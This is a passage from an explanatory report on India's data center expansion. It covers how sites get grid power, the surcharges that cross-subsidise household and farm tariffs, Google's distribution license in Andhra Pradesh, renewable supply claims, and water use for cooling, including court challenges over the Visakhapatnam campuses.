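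Some renewable plants in Gujarat and Rajasthan were still waiting for transmission lines in April 2026, and a data center built beside them may be able to use some of their daytime power. It would still need wind, storage or a strong grid connection for the other 14 hours of the day. Jamnagar has an advantage because it combines wind, solar, an existing industrial power supply and access to the coast, which few desert solar parks do.

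The central government's policy on where to build data centers is still mostly under discussion. Officials are considering locations away from large cities and closer to renewable power. But the government's main incentive, the tax holiday, has no published location requirement, so a data center serving foreign customers would qualify equally in Mumbai or Kutch.

The government could change this without a new law if the rules let it use the approvals it already controls. The IT ministry has to list each data center before a foreign company using it can claim the exemption. The ministry could give priority to sites with spare grid capacity, or require large data centers in crowded areas to have a confirmed power connection before listing them. This would affect only data centers whose foreign customers want the exemption, but those probably include many of the largest.

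Krishna Giri and Payal Seth of the Pahle India Foundation, a think tank, propose a stricter rule that would require every data center above a certain size to be "energy self-sufficient", The Star reports. If that meant generating power on site, the rule would effectively ban large data centers in cities, because a constant 1 GW supply needs about 6 GW of solar panels. If contracts with distant solar farms counted, companies could stay in Mumbai and the rule would not relieve the power lines into the city.

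Planning grid capacity for specific areas before developers choose their sites would probably have more effect. India already does this for renewable energy zones. Experience at Jamnagar suggests it can also work for large customers if some have already applied. Gujarat's hydrogen plans at Kandla lacked such applicants. For data centers, planners could offer connections in a few areas and order the lines once companies had paid deposits for a set share of the capacity.

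## Who will supply the electricity, and who pays for it?

Large data centers in India have a strong reason not to buy all their power from the local distribution company, or discom, because discoms charge businesses extra to keep electricity cheap for homes and farms. A company can legally avoid most of this extra charge by owning part of a solar or wind farm. Andhra Pradesh has approved a policy that might let Google avoid the charge by becoming its own discom, saving it roughly 17–34 billion rupees ($190–380 million) a year once its Visakhapatnam hub is full. Google has promised to pay for its own power lines and some batteries, but neither would replace the lost subsidy for homes and farms. With most of the renewable supply that companies have announced, their sites would still rely on other power stations after dark.

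### Ways to buy power, and what they cost

The simplest supplier is the discom, which buys the electricity and has to find replacement power when a plant breaks down. Most existing data centers probably get at least part of their supply from one, at a high price. In the journalist Katya Naidu's *Why Data Centres Are Charting An Off-Grid Path To Power Themselves* (2026), Ram Soni of the consultancy Praxis Global Alliance says data centers often pay 10–12 rupees per kWh. The price for industrial customers often includes a cross-subsidy of 2–4 rupees per kWh, charged on top of the average cost of supply so that the discom can sell to homes and farms below cost.

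Some states charge much less. Tamil Nadu offers industrial power at 7.25 rupees (Chavaly, 2026, *Andhra's Data Centre Policy*), although that may exclude fixed monthly charges and taxes. Discoms also offer discounts in solar hours to keep large customers, according to Girishkumar Kadam of the rating agency ICRA (quoted in Sharma, 2026, *BT Explainer*). A data center gains less from these discounts than a factory with a single day shift, because it uses more than half of its electricity outside those hours.

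Under open access, the data center pays two surcharges to the discom on top of the fees for carrying its power. The cross-subsidy surcharge replaces the customer's contribution to cheap household and farm power. The additional surcharge helps pay for power plants that the discom contracted when it expected to serve the customer. Gujarat's regulator set the additional surcharge at 0.82 rupees per kWh for April to September 2025, Power Peak Digest reports. If the generator delivers less than planned, the customer has to buy the difference from the discom or the market. NeevCloud seems to be counting on open access at Indore and Raipur, since its founder talks of buying renewable power from nearby states.

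A company that owns part of the power plant can avoid both surcharges. The rules treat a plant as "captive" if its users own at least 26% of it and consume at least 51% of its output, Chavaly explains. If officials later find that the plant failed either test, the users owe the surcharges with interest. NTT, a Japanese company with colocation sites in India, has captive solar and wind farms that feed the grid, which carries the power to its data centers. About 45–50% of the energy it uses is green, according to an interview with the data center entrepreneur Sharad Sanghi that Naidu cites.

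The surcharges are large compared with the investment needed to avoid them. Solar panels and batteries that supply a constant 1 GW would cost about $4.8 billion to build. If lenders provided 70% of the money, a 26% stake in the equity would cost the data center about $370 million. If the cross-subsidy surcharge were 2 rupees per kilowatt-hour and the additional surcharge matched Gujarat's rate, avoiding both would save the data center about $275 million a year and recover the cost of the stake in about 16 months.

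A customer large enough to connect directly to the interstate grid can also apply for GNA-RE, which is network access for renewable power only. The 68 MW of access that Tata Steel wanted to transfer along with its plant was GNA-RE. CTUIL should process access applications in 60–90 days under a procedure it finalized in April 2026, according to Power Peak Digest. This route is becoming more expensive because the government has been phasing out a waiver of interstate transmission charges for new solar and wind farms. A data center would also need a lot of storage or a second source of supply, because GNA-RE gives it no right to draw coal power on a windless night.

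State regulators set many of these charges and revise them often, so the table combines figures from several places into one illustrative state. It uses the earlier estimate of 6 rupees for constant power from new solar farms and batteries, and an assumed 1 rupee for the network. The surcharges are 2 rupees for cross-subsidy and a further 0.82 rupees, the figure from Gujarat.

| Route | Power | Network | Surcharges | Total (rupees per kWh) |
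|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discom | Included | Included | Cross-subsidy included | 10–12 |
| Open access, including GNA-RE | 6 | 1 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| Captive plant | 6 | 1 | None | 7 |
| Own license, if the surcharges apply | 6 | 1 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| Own license, if they don't | 6 | 1 | None | 7 |

Every option except buying from the discom needs backup for cloudy days, which would add to the total cost. Captive supply still looks far cheaper than a discom that charges 10 rupees. It saves almost nothing compared with Tamil Nadu's rate of 7.25 rupees, so a developer there might reasonably stay with the discom.

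### Google's license in Andhra Pradesh

In April 2026 the Andhra Pradesh cabinet approved a distribution license for Google's 1 GW campus, which covers 601 acres at three sites around Visakhapatnam, Power Peak Digest reports. Chavaly says no Indian state had done this for a technology company before. Distribution licenses normally go to state-owned distribution companies and a few private power companies such as Tata Power.

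On 22 April the state's energy department issued an order that opened the same status to other data center companies. A developer qualifies if its sites in the state have a combined connected load of at least 300 MW, according to Sharma. It may buy power from any lawful source, including renewable generators, captive plants and power exchanges, but may supply only data centers inside its licensed area. That seems to rule out reselling spare power to other kinds of customers, though one consultant told Naidu that license holders might do this.

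Google won't have to build its own distribution network. License holders will pay to use APTransco's lines, the head of the local state-owned discom said before the order came out, according to ThePrint's *Andhra to be 1st state to give discom license to pvt firms*. The state had not disclosed the fee as of late April.

The policy partly protects the existing discoms. Chavaly reports that their current customers can't move to the new license holders, which must also arrange standby power. But Google doesn't have to build power plants or batteries, or tell grid operators how much electricity it expects to use each hour. She puts the minimum share of renewable power at 51%, while South First reported 70%. The state may have raised the requirement, or the higher figure may include other commitments.

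Sharma wrote in May that Google had received the license, but a cabinet decision is not enough. Companies must apply to the Andhra Pradesh Electricity Regulatory Commission (APERC), and it is unclear whether APERC has ruled on Google. APERC's *Public Notice* (2026) announced a petition from AP Rural Agriculture Power Limited, which wants a similar license to supply the state's farms. An application from Google would presumably go through the same public process.

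The policy could also fail in court. The strongest legal case against it is in *AP Govt’s Data Center Deemed Distribution Licence Policy (DDL) is Legally Unsustainable*, by the civil rights group Human Rights Forum. The group argues that distribution means supplying someone else, so a company that consumes all of its own electricity cannot be a distributor. It cites Supreme Court rulings against the metals company Sesa Sterlite and Indian Railways, both of which had claimed the benefits of a license for power they used themselves. Developers of special economic zones do hold such licenses, but under a specific law, and they supply many separate businesses.

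Google might answer that it will have customers too. It names AdaniConneX and Airtel's data center company, Nxtra, as partners in the hub, and Outlook Business' *Andhra Govt Allots 480 Acres for Adani-Google AI Data Centre in Visakhapatnam* lists several more companies from the Adani and Airtel groups. If some of these companies own data halls and buy electricity from the license holder, the campus would look more like an ordinary distribution area. But the state's order is for projects by a single developer, which makes this argument harder to make.

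The railways ruling matters most for the cost of Google's power. The court made the railways pay both surcharges even though they claimed to be a licensed distributor, according to Whalesbook's *AP's Google Power Deal Risks Wider DISCOM Strain*. If Google also has to pay them, its power will cost about the same as under open access, and the license will give it little beyond more control over purchasing.

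### What the discom would lose

The All India Power Engineers Federation (AIPEF), which represents power-sector engineers, assumes that the license would exempt Google from both surcharges. It called on the state to withdraw the license for that reason in a resolution of 12 June, which the anti-privatization group AIFAP published as *AIPEF demands Immediate review and withdrawal of the special distribution licence/status* (2026).

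AIPEF expects the hub to use about 11.4 TWh a year, which is probably too high because it assumes 1.3 GW running at full power all year. At 1.4 GW and a load factor of 70%, the hub would use 8.6 TWh. A cross-subsidy of 2–4 rupees per kWh would then raise 17–34 billion rupees a year, or about 320–650 rupees for each of the state's roughly 53 million people. Over ten years, it would raise 170–340 billion rupees, comparable to the 220 billion rupees of other incentives the state has offered the project.

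This is potential income that the discom does not earn today. It would earn the full amount only if it could supply Google at close to its average cost. New power for a constant load could easily cost more than that, especially at night, so the true loss is probably smaller.

Blocking the license might not recover the money either, because Google could buy 26% of the solar and wind farms that supply it and avoid the surcharges under the captive rules, as NTT can. The license has attracted most of the criticism, but the captive exemption may cost discoms more because it is available in every state and to customers far smaller than 300 MW.

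Other companies will want the license if Google keeps it. Chavaly mentions Reliance and the property developer RMZ as likely early beneficiaries. ThePrint reports that steel and pharmaceutical companies had also asked for licenses, although the final order covers only data centers. Naidu says some experts expect Maharashtra to follow. A license there might hurt discoms more, because Mumbai's data centers are already paying customers. The damage would depend largely on whether Maharashtra copied Andhra Pradesh's ban on existing customers switching.

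### Matching a year's use is easier than supplying every hour

Companies often call a data center renewable-powered when they buy as much renewable electricity over a year as the site uses. The site can still run mostly on other power.

A data center that draws a constant 100 MW uses 876 GWh a year. Adani Green's solar farms averaged 24% of their capacity in FY26, according to Power Peak Digest. At that rate, 417 MW of panels would produce as much electricity as the data center uses in a year, and the owner could report 100% solar power. But if the panels generate only between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m., they can directly supply at most 42% of what the site uses. Other power stations would have to supply at least 508 GWh, and an equal amount of surplus solar would go to the grid in the middle of the day.

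The surplus still cuts emissions if it replaces coal power. On the sunniest days it may replace only other solar power, since grid operators are already limiting how much solar farms can supply.

The table sorts the main announced arrangements by how much of a site's electricity use they could cover. The first four could match some or all of a year's use, and the last three might also supply electricity for part of the night.

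| Buyer or project | Planned supply | Timing | Are the plants new and nearby? | What it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 1 GW of renewable projects with CleanMax and Fourth Partner Energy | Not stated | Apparently new, locations not stated | A year's use at its 168 MW Jamnagar site |
| Reliance, Andhra Pradesh | 6 GW of solar | Planned | New, same state | A year's use at a 1 GW data center |
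| NTT | Captive solar and wind farms | Operating | Existing | Part of a year's use |
| Amazon Web Services, Sify, ST Telemedia | 100% renewable targets | 2030, 2027 and 2026 | Not stated | Probably a year's use |
| Reliance, Jamnagar | Clean power from Kutch for the first 120 MW | End of 2026 | Reliance's own projects, same state | Depends on storage |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | Clean power plants and batteries, sizes not stated | Battery program over three years from December 2026 | New, local grid | Some evening hours |
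| CleanMax, Andhra Pradesh | 3 GW of wind and solar, 1 GW of pumped storage | Within five years | New, same state | About half of a year's use and part of the night |

Das Gupta lists the colocation companies' targets, along with that of NxtGen, an Indian operator that was aiming for 100% renewable power by 2025. These targets are weaker evidence than a contract for a specific plant, because a company can often meet a target by buying power from an existing solar farm, which adds nothing to India's supply.

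None of the arrangements in the table involves gas or nuclear power, and only CleanMax's includes pumped storage. CleanMax signed a memorandum with Andhra Pradesh worth about 500 billion rupees ($5.6 billion), according to India Education Diary's *CleanMax Signs MoU with Andhra Pradesh to Invest ~₹50,000 crore* (2026). The project is meant to power a "2 GW compute factory", but its wind and solar farms would generate far too little electricity to do so. If they averaged 25% of capacity, close to what Adani Green's farms achieved in FY26, they would produce 6.6 TWh a year. A 2 GW site would use 12.3 TWh a year at a load factor of 70%, or 17.2 TWh if the 2 GW were only IT load and the PUE were 1.4.

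Storage would fall further short. A 1 GW pumped storage plant with six hours of storage would hold 6 GWh, while the site would use nearly 20 GWh between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m. The plant could cover the evening peak, when the grid is under the most strain, but the site would need other power for the rest of the night.

Adani's plans are larger and less specific. The group wants to invest $100 billion in renewable-powered AI data centers by 2035, according to EconoTimes' *India’s AI Data-Center Push Could Benefit Power and Electronics Suppliers*. Adani Green runs 19.3 GW of renewable plants, but much of that output presumably has buyers already, and they would need other power if Adani's data centers used it. Adani Green's batteries at Khavda hold 1,376 MWh, about a tenth of the storage a constant 1 GW load would need to run on solar alone.

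Google's arrangement could be the most useful to its neighbors, because the batteries will be on the local discom's system. Chavaly proposes that APERC require any storage Google installs to support the grid at peak hours, typically 6 to 9 p.m., for a fee. Supplying the hub's first phase, at up to 470 MW, for those three hours would take about 1.4 GWh of storage. At $125 per kWh, the batteries would cost $176 million, or just over 1% of Google's investment. If Google funds only a small demonstration project, the batteries will make little difference.

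### Does Google pay its full costs?

Alexander Smith, Google's regional head of infrastructure and energy, said in October that the company "fully funds the cost of required power infrastructure upgrades", according to The New Indian Express. A December announcement, reported by the same newspaper, was narrower and committed Google to funding *dedicated* transmission for the hub. Google will also support programs to lower electricity bills.

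Paying for dedicated lines should be easy. AIPEF estimates that APTransco will need to spend 5–7 billion rupees ($56–78 million), possibly more, on the network for Google. That looks low, because the Achyutapuram substation alone cost 8.75 billion rupees. But even that amount is less than 1% of what Google plans to invest.

The cost of the shared network is harder to assign. The Pendurthi substation and its interstate lines will cost about 84 billion rupees, and planners designed them for hydrogen plants, so Google may not regard them as an upgrade its hub requires. If financing and upkeep came to 12% of that a year, the scheme would cost about 10 billion rupees annually, or about 0.006 rupees per kWh spread over all the electricity India uses. Few households would notice that increase, although the cost of many such schemes would add up.

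APTransco's own network is a bigger risk to people in Andhra Pradesh, because fewer customers share the cost. If most of the planned data centers never open, other customers could have to pay for the unused lines. The amount would depend partly on Google's network fee.

AIPEF wants the state to publish its studies of the hub's effect on the grid, tariffs and other customers. Smith says independent assessments of grid stability and power supply take place 12 to 24 months before a Google project begins. The public could better judge Google's promise if the company also published these assessments and its network fee.

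Meta has made a similar commitment at Jamnagar, where it will cover the energy and water costs of its 168 MW data center, EconoTimes reports. Customers ordinarily pay for the electricity they use, so this commitment doesn't settle who pays for the wider grid expansion.

### Who pays for the evening and the cloudy days?

If a data center buys cheap solar power for the day and turns to the discom when its own supply runs short, the discom has to supply it during the hours when power is most expensive. The price of standby power could therefore matter as much as the surcharges.

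Suppose a discom keeps 1 GW of coal capacity available for a data center, and that capacity cost an illustrative $1.2 billion to build. Financing and upkeep at 12% a year would cost $144 million, or about 13 billion rupees, however little the plant ran. If the data center needed it for 200 hours a year, the discom would have to charge 65 rupees per kWh to recover that, before fuel. A tariff of 10–12 rupees would recover less than a fifth of it, and other customers would pay the difference.

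A fixed yearly standby charge based on the maximum power the data center can request would fix this. It would also encourage the operator to install batteries, since more storage would lower the charge. Andhra Pradesh requires standby arrangements, but without an adequate charge, the discom could be worse off than if Google were an ordinary customer.

### What this means for household and farm tariffs

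Data centers used only about 0.5% of India's electricity in 2026, so they can't have affected household and farm tariffs much so far. The concern is that they will raise tariffs as they grow, but the evidence for this is indirect.

Discoms were already losing money in FY23, when their revenue fell short of their costs by 0.45 rupees per kWh and their accumulated losses stood at 6.48 trillion rupees ($72 billion), Ministry of Power (2024) told the Rajya Sabha. The ministry blamed late tariff decisions, poor billing and collection, unpaid bills from state government departments and problems with subsidies. Data centers did not cause these problems, and income from them would not fix them.

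But discoms with losses on that scale can't easily give up their best customers. Commercial and industrial users account for as much as 40–43% of electricity demand, according to Kadam, quoted by Naidu, and some are already leaving for renewable power under open access. If data centers added 161 TWh of demand by FY32 and paid no cross-subsidy on it, discoms would forgo 320–640 billion rupees ($3.6–7.2 billion) a year.

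Household tariffs wouldn't have to rise by that amount, because discoms don't receive the money now. Tariffs are more likely to rise if existing customers leave as well, or if discoms build lines and reserve power plants for data centers that don't pay for them. States can limit the risk of unpaid costs by collecting deposits and fixed charges in advance. Keeping existing customers is harder while the captive rules let any large business save several rupees per kWh.

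Farms depend most on the cross-subsidy, and in Andhra Pradesh they may also soon get a new supplier. If APERC approves the petition from AP Rural Agriculture Power, the existing discoms could transfer some of their most costly customers to it. The new company would have few high-paying customers to cover the losses on farm supply, so the state would probably have to fund cheap farm power from its budget or keep collecting the money through other customers' bills.

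## Is there enough water to cool them?

India has enough water to cool all the data centers its investment target could pay for, but some cities where developers want to build are already short of water. A 1 GW site cooled by evaporating water would use about 43 million liters a day, roughly a tenth of Visakhapatnam's supply. Google has chosen air cooling in Visakhapatnam, which uses almost no water but perhaps 100 MW more power. Judges have yet to decide whether one of its campuses could still harm the city's water by damaging the streams that feed a reservoir. At other coastal sites, cooling with treated sewage or desalinated seawater would probably cost less than air cooling.

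### Three ways to remove heat

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. A cooling system has to carry that heat out of the building and release it outdoors, and a site's water use depends mostly on how the system releases the heat.

In evaporative cooling, water that has absorbed the heat flows through a tower while fans blow air past it. Some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. The operator has to replace what evaporates and also drain some of the remaining water because salts build up in it.

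Air cooling works like a large household air conditioner. Compressors and fans push the heat into the outside air through metal coils, so no water evaporates. The compressors use more electricity than they would with a cooling tower, especially on hot days.

Closed-loop liquid cooling pumps a coolant through plates attached to the chips and back again. Many AI chips need it because they produce too much heat for air to remove. The same liquid circulates for years, but a closed loop doesn't necessarily save water, because it only carries heat out of the data hall. If a cooling tower then releases the heat, the site can use as much water as any other.

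The weather affects how much electricity a site must use to save water. On a dry inland afternoon at 40°C and 20% humidity, evaporation can cool water to about 23°C, compared with only about 29°C on the coast at 34°C and 70% humidity. Damp air makes evaporation less useful and also rules out the cheapest alternative, blowing in outside air, which can save both water and power for much of the year in a cool country. Sites in Visakhapatnam or Chennai therefore have to run compressors in nearly every month.

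Newer AI hardware may avoid this problem. Some chips accept coolant as warm as 45°C, and fans alone can cool a liquid to that temperature on a 34°C day. A site full of such chips could use little water and relatively little electricity. It would still need compressors to cool its other equipment and any ordinary servers in the same building.

### Water and power for 1 GW of computers

Engineers measure water use with water usage effectiveness (WUE), the liters a data center consumes per kilowatt-hour (kWh) used by its computers. A typical figure for evaporative cooling is 1.8, which roughly matches a calculation from basic physics. Evaporating about 1.5 liters of water removes 1 kWh of heat. If the cooling equipment adds 0.2 kWh of heat for each kWh the computers use, the total rises to about 1.8 liters.

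In one day, 1 GW of computers at full power uses 24 million kWh:

24 million kWh × 1.8 liters per kWh ≈ 43 million liters a day

A speaker at a public meeting in Visakhapatnam gave nearly the same figure, 40 million liters, according to NYOOOZ's *Visakhapatnam data-centre debate puts water and power readiness in focus* (2026). At a more realistic load factor of 70%, the site would use about 30 million liters.

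Power stations use water too. The table assumes that coal supplies 58% of the electricity (the fossil share estimated earlier for FY32) and that a coal plant with freshwater cooling towers uses 3 liters per kWh. The PUE figures are illustrative values for a coastal Indian city.

| 1 GW of computers at full power | Evaporative cooling | Air cooling |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Power for the whole site | 1.3 GW | 1.4 GW |
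| Water used on site | 43 million liters a day | Almost none |
| Water used at power stations | 54 million liters a day | 58 million liters a day |
| **Total water** | **97 million liters a day** | **58 million liters a day** |

Air cooling still saves water overall, because generating the extra electricity uses only about 4 million liters of water. But with this much coal in the electricity mix, the power stations supplying a data center would use more water than the data center itself, even if it used evaporative cooling. Solar and wind farms use very little, so replacing the coal would save more water than changing the cooling system. The location of the coal plants also matters, because some on the coast, including NTPC's Simhadri plant near Visakhapatnam, cool with seawater and put less strain on rivers.

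Desalinated seawater could also cool the data centers themselves. Desalination takes roughly 3.5 kWh per cubic meter, so producing 43 million liters a day would need about 6 MW. Cooling without evaporation would need about 100 MW of extra power, which would cost $57 million a year at 6.5 cents per kWh. Desalinated water would cost $16 million a year at an assumed $1 per cubic meter, and treated sewage is usually even cheaper.

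A developer may still have good reasons to choose air cooling. It avoids the wait for a desalination plant and pipeline, and a burst water pipe cannot shut down the computers. It is also easier to defend to residents who are short of water. But giving up 100 MW is a major drawback where the grid is the main constraint.

If the 13 GW of data centers that the $200 billion might buy all used evaporative cooling at a 70% load factor, they would consume about 390 million liters of water a day. That is only around 0.02% of the water India withdraws, most of which goes to farms, but it is almost as much as Visakhapatnam's entire supply. Whether there is enough water therefore depends far more on where the data centers are built than on the national total.

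### How much water will Google use?

Visakhapatnam gets 410 million liters of water a day and needs 480 million, according to AsiaOne's *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026). Evaporative cooling for 1 GW of computers at full power would increase that shortage by about 60%.

Alexander Smith, Google's regional infrastructure head, said the company's own water assessment also "pointed to pressure on the local watershed" and that Google chose air cooling from the start because of this, The New Indian Express reported in October. Google's partner AdaniConneX will use air cooling too.

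The environmental approvals support the claim that the hub will use little water. In April, the state authority cleared the Tarluvada and Rambilli campuses on the basis that they would use a combined 501,000 liters a day, including 446,000 of fresh water, according to The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre*. The plan for the third campus, at Adavivaram and Mudasarlova, lists 307,000 liters a day, including 246,000 of fresh water, according to an objection the Human Rights Forum filed in May. Together, the three would use about 0.7 million liters of fresh water a day, or 0.17% of the city's supply.

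The forum called the third campus's water figure "implausible by orders of magnitude" for a 512 MW site. That would be true if the site used evaporative cooling, because 512 MW of computers would then need about 22 million liters a day, some 70 times the total in the plan. The figure is plausible with air cooling. But the forum says the plan describes no cooling system, so officials approved the campus without a written description of the equipment that determines its water use. The conditions that The News Minute lists for the first two campuses cover waste, effluent, rooftop solar panels and tree planting, but not cooling. A binding limit on fresh water would make Google's choice mandatory.

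A more recent promise is harder to interpret because The New Indian Express, which reported it, gave no time period. People with knowledge of the project said in October that the three sites would together use less fresh water than an Olympic swimming pool holds, and that about 80% of it would go to landscaping, kitchens and facilities for workers. A pool holds about 2.5 million liters, and the volumes in the clearance documents would fill one in less than four days. If the promise covers a whole year, the sites would use about 1% of what their plans request.

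The source of the water is also in dispute. AsiaOne reports that opponents point to a 20-year water guarantee for the project, while the state says it will use no rural or residential water. But the clearances for Tarluvada and Rambilli list the state's rural water supply department as the source, and the forum says the third campus's plan also relies on a rural scheme. The arrangements may have changed since, because the October account describes dedicated industrial connections. Separate pipes would keep the campuses off municipal lines but could still carry water from a river or reservoir that residents depend on. The state could settle the question by publishing the volume it has guaranteed and where it will come from.

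Google has also promised that by 2030 it will replenish 120% of the fresh water it consumes. This applies across the company's operations, so it could meet the target with projects far from Visakhapatnam. Even if it replenished 120% of the planned consumption locally, that would be only about 0.8 million liters a day, compared with a shortage of 70 million.

### What if the other developers use evaporation?

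*Oppose Setting up of 6.5 GW AI Data Centers in Visakhapatnam*, by the campaign group Stop Dirty Data Centers, estimates that data centers around the city would need 200 million liters of water a day, about half the city's supply. The estimate assumes that 8 GW of projects would use 1 liter per kWh. That rate is moderate, but the total includes a canceled 100 MW project and assumes that every site runs at full power all year. It also counts about 2.5 GW of Google campuses as if they used water for cooling.

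Removing those campuses and the canceled project leaves 5.4 GW. At the group's water-use rate and a 70% load factor, these sites would use about 90 million liters a day, which is 22% of the city's supply and still more than the present shortage. The group lists nearly all of these projects as having land but none as under construction, so the state still has time to require air cooling or recycled water.

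Approving each campus separately makes this total easy to miss. Free Press Journal's *Vizag's 6,500MW AI Data Centre Push* reports that environmental groups want an independent review of all the projects together and say they do not oppose investment. Nara Lokesh, the state's IT minister, told the state assembly in August that opponents were spreading deliberate misinformation about water, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Deliberate Misinformation on Vizag Data Centres' Environmental, Water Requirements* (2026). He is probably right that the largest estimates for Google's campuses are wrong. A joint review would show whether the largest estimates for the other campuses are also wrong.

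The state tried to restrict social media posts about the data centers, and police stopped left-wing parties and citizens' groups from campaigning against them, according to The News Minute's *HRF condemns Vizag police curbs on campaigns against hyperscale data centres*.

### The reservoir, the sanctuary and the courts

Even with air cooling, the campus at Adavivaram and Mudasarlova could affect local water. The Human Rights Forum says the site is 120 meters from the Mudasarlova reservoir, which supplies drinking water to Vizag. In *Rescind Environmental Clearance for Vizag Hyperscale Data Center at Adavivaram-Mudasarlova*, the group says the clearance granted on 10 June does not discuss the effect on drainage, runoff or groundwater. It also alleges that contractors were leveling ground and felling trees there from at least February, months before the approval.

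AdaniConneX plans to treat and reuse domestic wastewater on site and release none into the reservoir, The New Indian Express reported. This would prevent one kind of pollution, but opponents mainly worry about earthworks blocking streams. Fuel spills are another risk, because the site will store diesel for about 279 MW of backup generators, which the forum says would burn 110,000 liters an hour.

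Opponents are challenging the hub in two places, one of which is the Andhra Pradesh High Court. Bolisetty Satyanarayana, an environmental activist, has asked the court to cancel the hub's clearance and its allotment of 160 acres, according to The New Indian Express' *PIL filed in Andhra Pradesh HC against allotment of temple land* (2026). He argues that the land belongs to a temple and that the clearance covers constructing the buildings but not operating them. He also told the court that the city had suffered serious water shortages since 2015, according to Pratap's *Google-Adani data centre will not affect environment*.

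On 24 August, the court declined to halt construction. It told the state to allow work only with all the necessary permissions and to file a single reply for every department involved, according to The News Minute's *Andhra HC tells state govt to ensure all clearances*. The state's lawyers said the temple had leased the land, not transferred it, and would earn about 260 million rupees ($2.9 million) a year. *PIL In AP High Court Challenges Google-Adani Data Centre Project At Visakhapatnam* (Verma, 2026) reports that in mid-September the state was still assuring the court that it had taken steps to protect the environment. The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition itself by early December.

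The second is the National Green Tribunal, a specialist court for environmental disputes. The Human Rights Forum has brought three cases there, AsiaOne reports, probably one for each campus. Boddu Ganga Rao, a former city councillor, has filed a separate appeal against the June clearance for the 177-billion-rupee ($2 billion) campus beside the reservoir. He says the site is immediately uphill from the water, that excavation could block seven streams feeding it, and that nobody independently studied the catchment. In October the tribunal asked the central government to respond and set the next hearing for the 26th, Thyagarajan reports in *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance*. The tribunal does not appear to have decided any of the four cases.

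The main legal argument is about how close the campuses are to the Kambalakonda Wildlife Sanctuary. The state authority treated the campuses as ordinary building projects in Category B2, which need neither a full environmental impact assessment nor a public hearing. The forum says any Category B project within 10 km of a protected wildlife area must go to the central government as a Category A project, which needs both. It cites the developer's plan, which puts the reservoir campus 0.86 km from the sanctuary. Ganga Rao's appeal gives that distance as 750 meters. The Tarluvada site is 1.53 km from the sanctuary, according to its clearance.

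These differences hardly matter, since every figure is far below 10 km. According to the developer's plan, the campus is outside the sanctuary's official buffer zone, but the forum argues that only the distance to the sanctuary counts. The tribunal therefore has to decide whether the 10 km rule applies to projects approved as buildings. If it does, the clearances look very hard to defend.

Losing would delay Google. A full assessment with a public hearing could easily take a year, because it normally needs at least one season of field surveys. If the tribunal also stopped work at Tarluvada, where construction is furthest along, the first phase would probably slip from 2028 into 2029. The builders could have avoided much of this risk by commissioning an independent study of the streams before they started. A study would have cost very little compared with a $2 billion campus, and one would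 still be useful now.

### Chennai, Hyderabad and Mumbai

The next table shows how much water data centers in four locations would need if they all used evaporative cooling. The estimates use a WUE of 1.8 and a load factor of 70%, and treat the capacity figures as IT load. Supply figures for the three larger cities are approximate. The capacity figures for Chennai and Mumbai each combine what was operating in 2025 with the upcoming projects on the power ministry's list.

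| Location | City supply (million liters a day) | Data centers | Water needed (million liters a day) | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visakhapatnam | 410 | 2 GW (Google and Digital Connexion) | 60 | 15% |
| Chennai | 1,100 | 3.3 GW | 99 | 9% |
| Hyderabad | 2,500 | 1.5 GW (Shadnagar only) | 45 | 2% |
| Mumbai and Navi Mumbai | 4,000 (Mumbai only) | 1.5 GW | 45 | 1% |

Chennai has the most experience with shortages. Its main reservoirs almost dried up in the summer of 2019, and the city now relies partly on desalination plants at Minjur and Nemmeli, designed to produce a combined 350 million liters a day. Two other plants, at Koyambedu and Kodungaiyur, purify sewage for industry and can supply about 90 million liters a day. The upcoming projects on the ministry's list would need all of this purified sewage, and factories already use much of it. To supply the data centers without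 taking drinking water, Chennai would have to build more of these plants. It should have time to do so, because developers are unlikely to finish everything on the list by the planned dates.

The choice is harder in Hyderabad, where dry summer air makes evaporative cooling especially effective, but the city is far from the sea and pumps much of its water more than 100 km from the Krishna and Godavari rivers. Treated sewage is an alternative. Hyderabad has been building enough plants to treat roughly 2,000 million liters a day, and Shadnagar would need only about 2% of this, but the site is some 50 km south of the city, so someone would have to pay for a long pipeline. The developer could also use air cooling, which would add about 150 MW of power demand at a site that is already very large for the local grid.

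In Mumbai, power is a bigger constraint than water. Data centers would need only about 1% of the city's water, while the power lines into Mumbai are already congested. Switching 1.5 GW of computers from evaporative to air cooling would add about 150 MW of demand to those lines. The water supply still depends on the monsoon, which fills the city's lakes for the year, so officials sometimes restrict supply after weak rains.

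Data centers could use recycled water for cooling. Navi Mumbai has two plants that treat sewage for its industrial belt, where many of the region's data centers stand, and each can produce about 20 million liters a day. The 790 MW of data centers operating in and around Mumbai in 2025 would need about 24 million liters a day if they all used evaporative cooling. The two plants could supply this if factories did not need the water, and expanding them would probably be easier than bringing another power line into the city.

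### What operators have to disclose

India has no environmental approval process designed for data centers and apparently no plan to create one. In August, Sudha Murty, a member of the upper house of Parliament, asked the environment ministry whether it would introduce separate standards for data centers and track how efficiently they use water. She also asked about guidelines on recycled water and keeping data center parks within local groundwater limits. Kirti Vardhan Singh, the junior environment minister, replied that data centers come under the existing rules for construction projects, according to The News Minute's *No separate environmental clearance framework for AI data centres*.

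Those rules depend on floor area, which is a poor guide to a data center's impact. The campus beside the Mudasarlova reservoir has about 123,000 square meters of floor space for 512 MW. An office complex of the same size might draw 10 MW. The Tarluvada and Rambilli campuses each have about 149,000 square meters, just under the 150,000 at which a project moves into a different category. A threshold based on electrical load or water use would be more relevant and harder to avoid.

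An operator whose project needs clearance must state its expected water use in the application, then report twice a year on whether it is meeting the conditions. India's 1,000 largest listed companies must also publish their water consumption, so Reliance has to report a total for its whole business. That rule does not cover Google's Indian subsidiary, which is not listed. None of these rules appears to require operators to publish the WUE of each site, which a city would need to check a promise like Google's.

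Publishing water usage effectiveness (WUE) alone could mislead, because an operator can lower it by using more electricity. An air-cooled site would report almost no water use even if the coal plants supplying it used tens of millions of liters a day. Regulators should ask for both WUE and power usage effectiveness (PUE), along with the source of the water. Monthly figures would be better than yearly ones, since cooling needs the most water in the hot months before the monsoon, when city reservoirs are usually at their lowest.

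## How much land is needed, and where will it come from?

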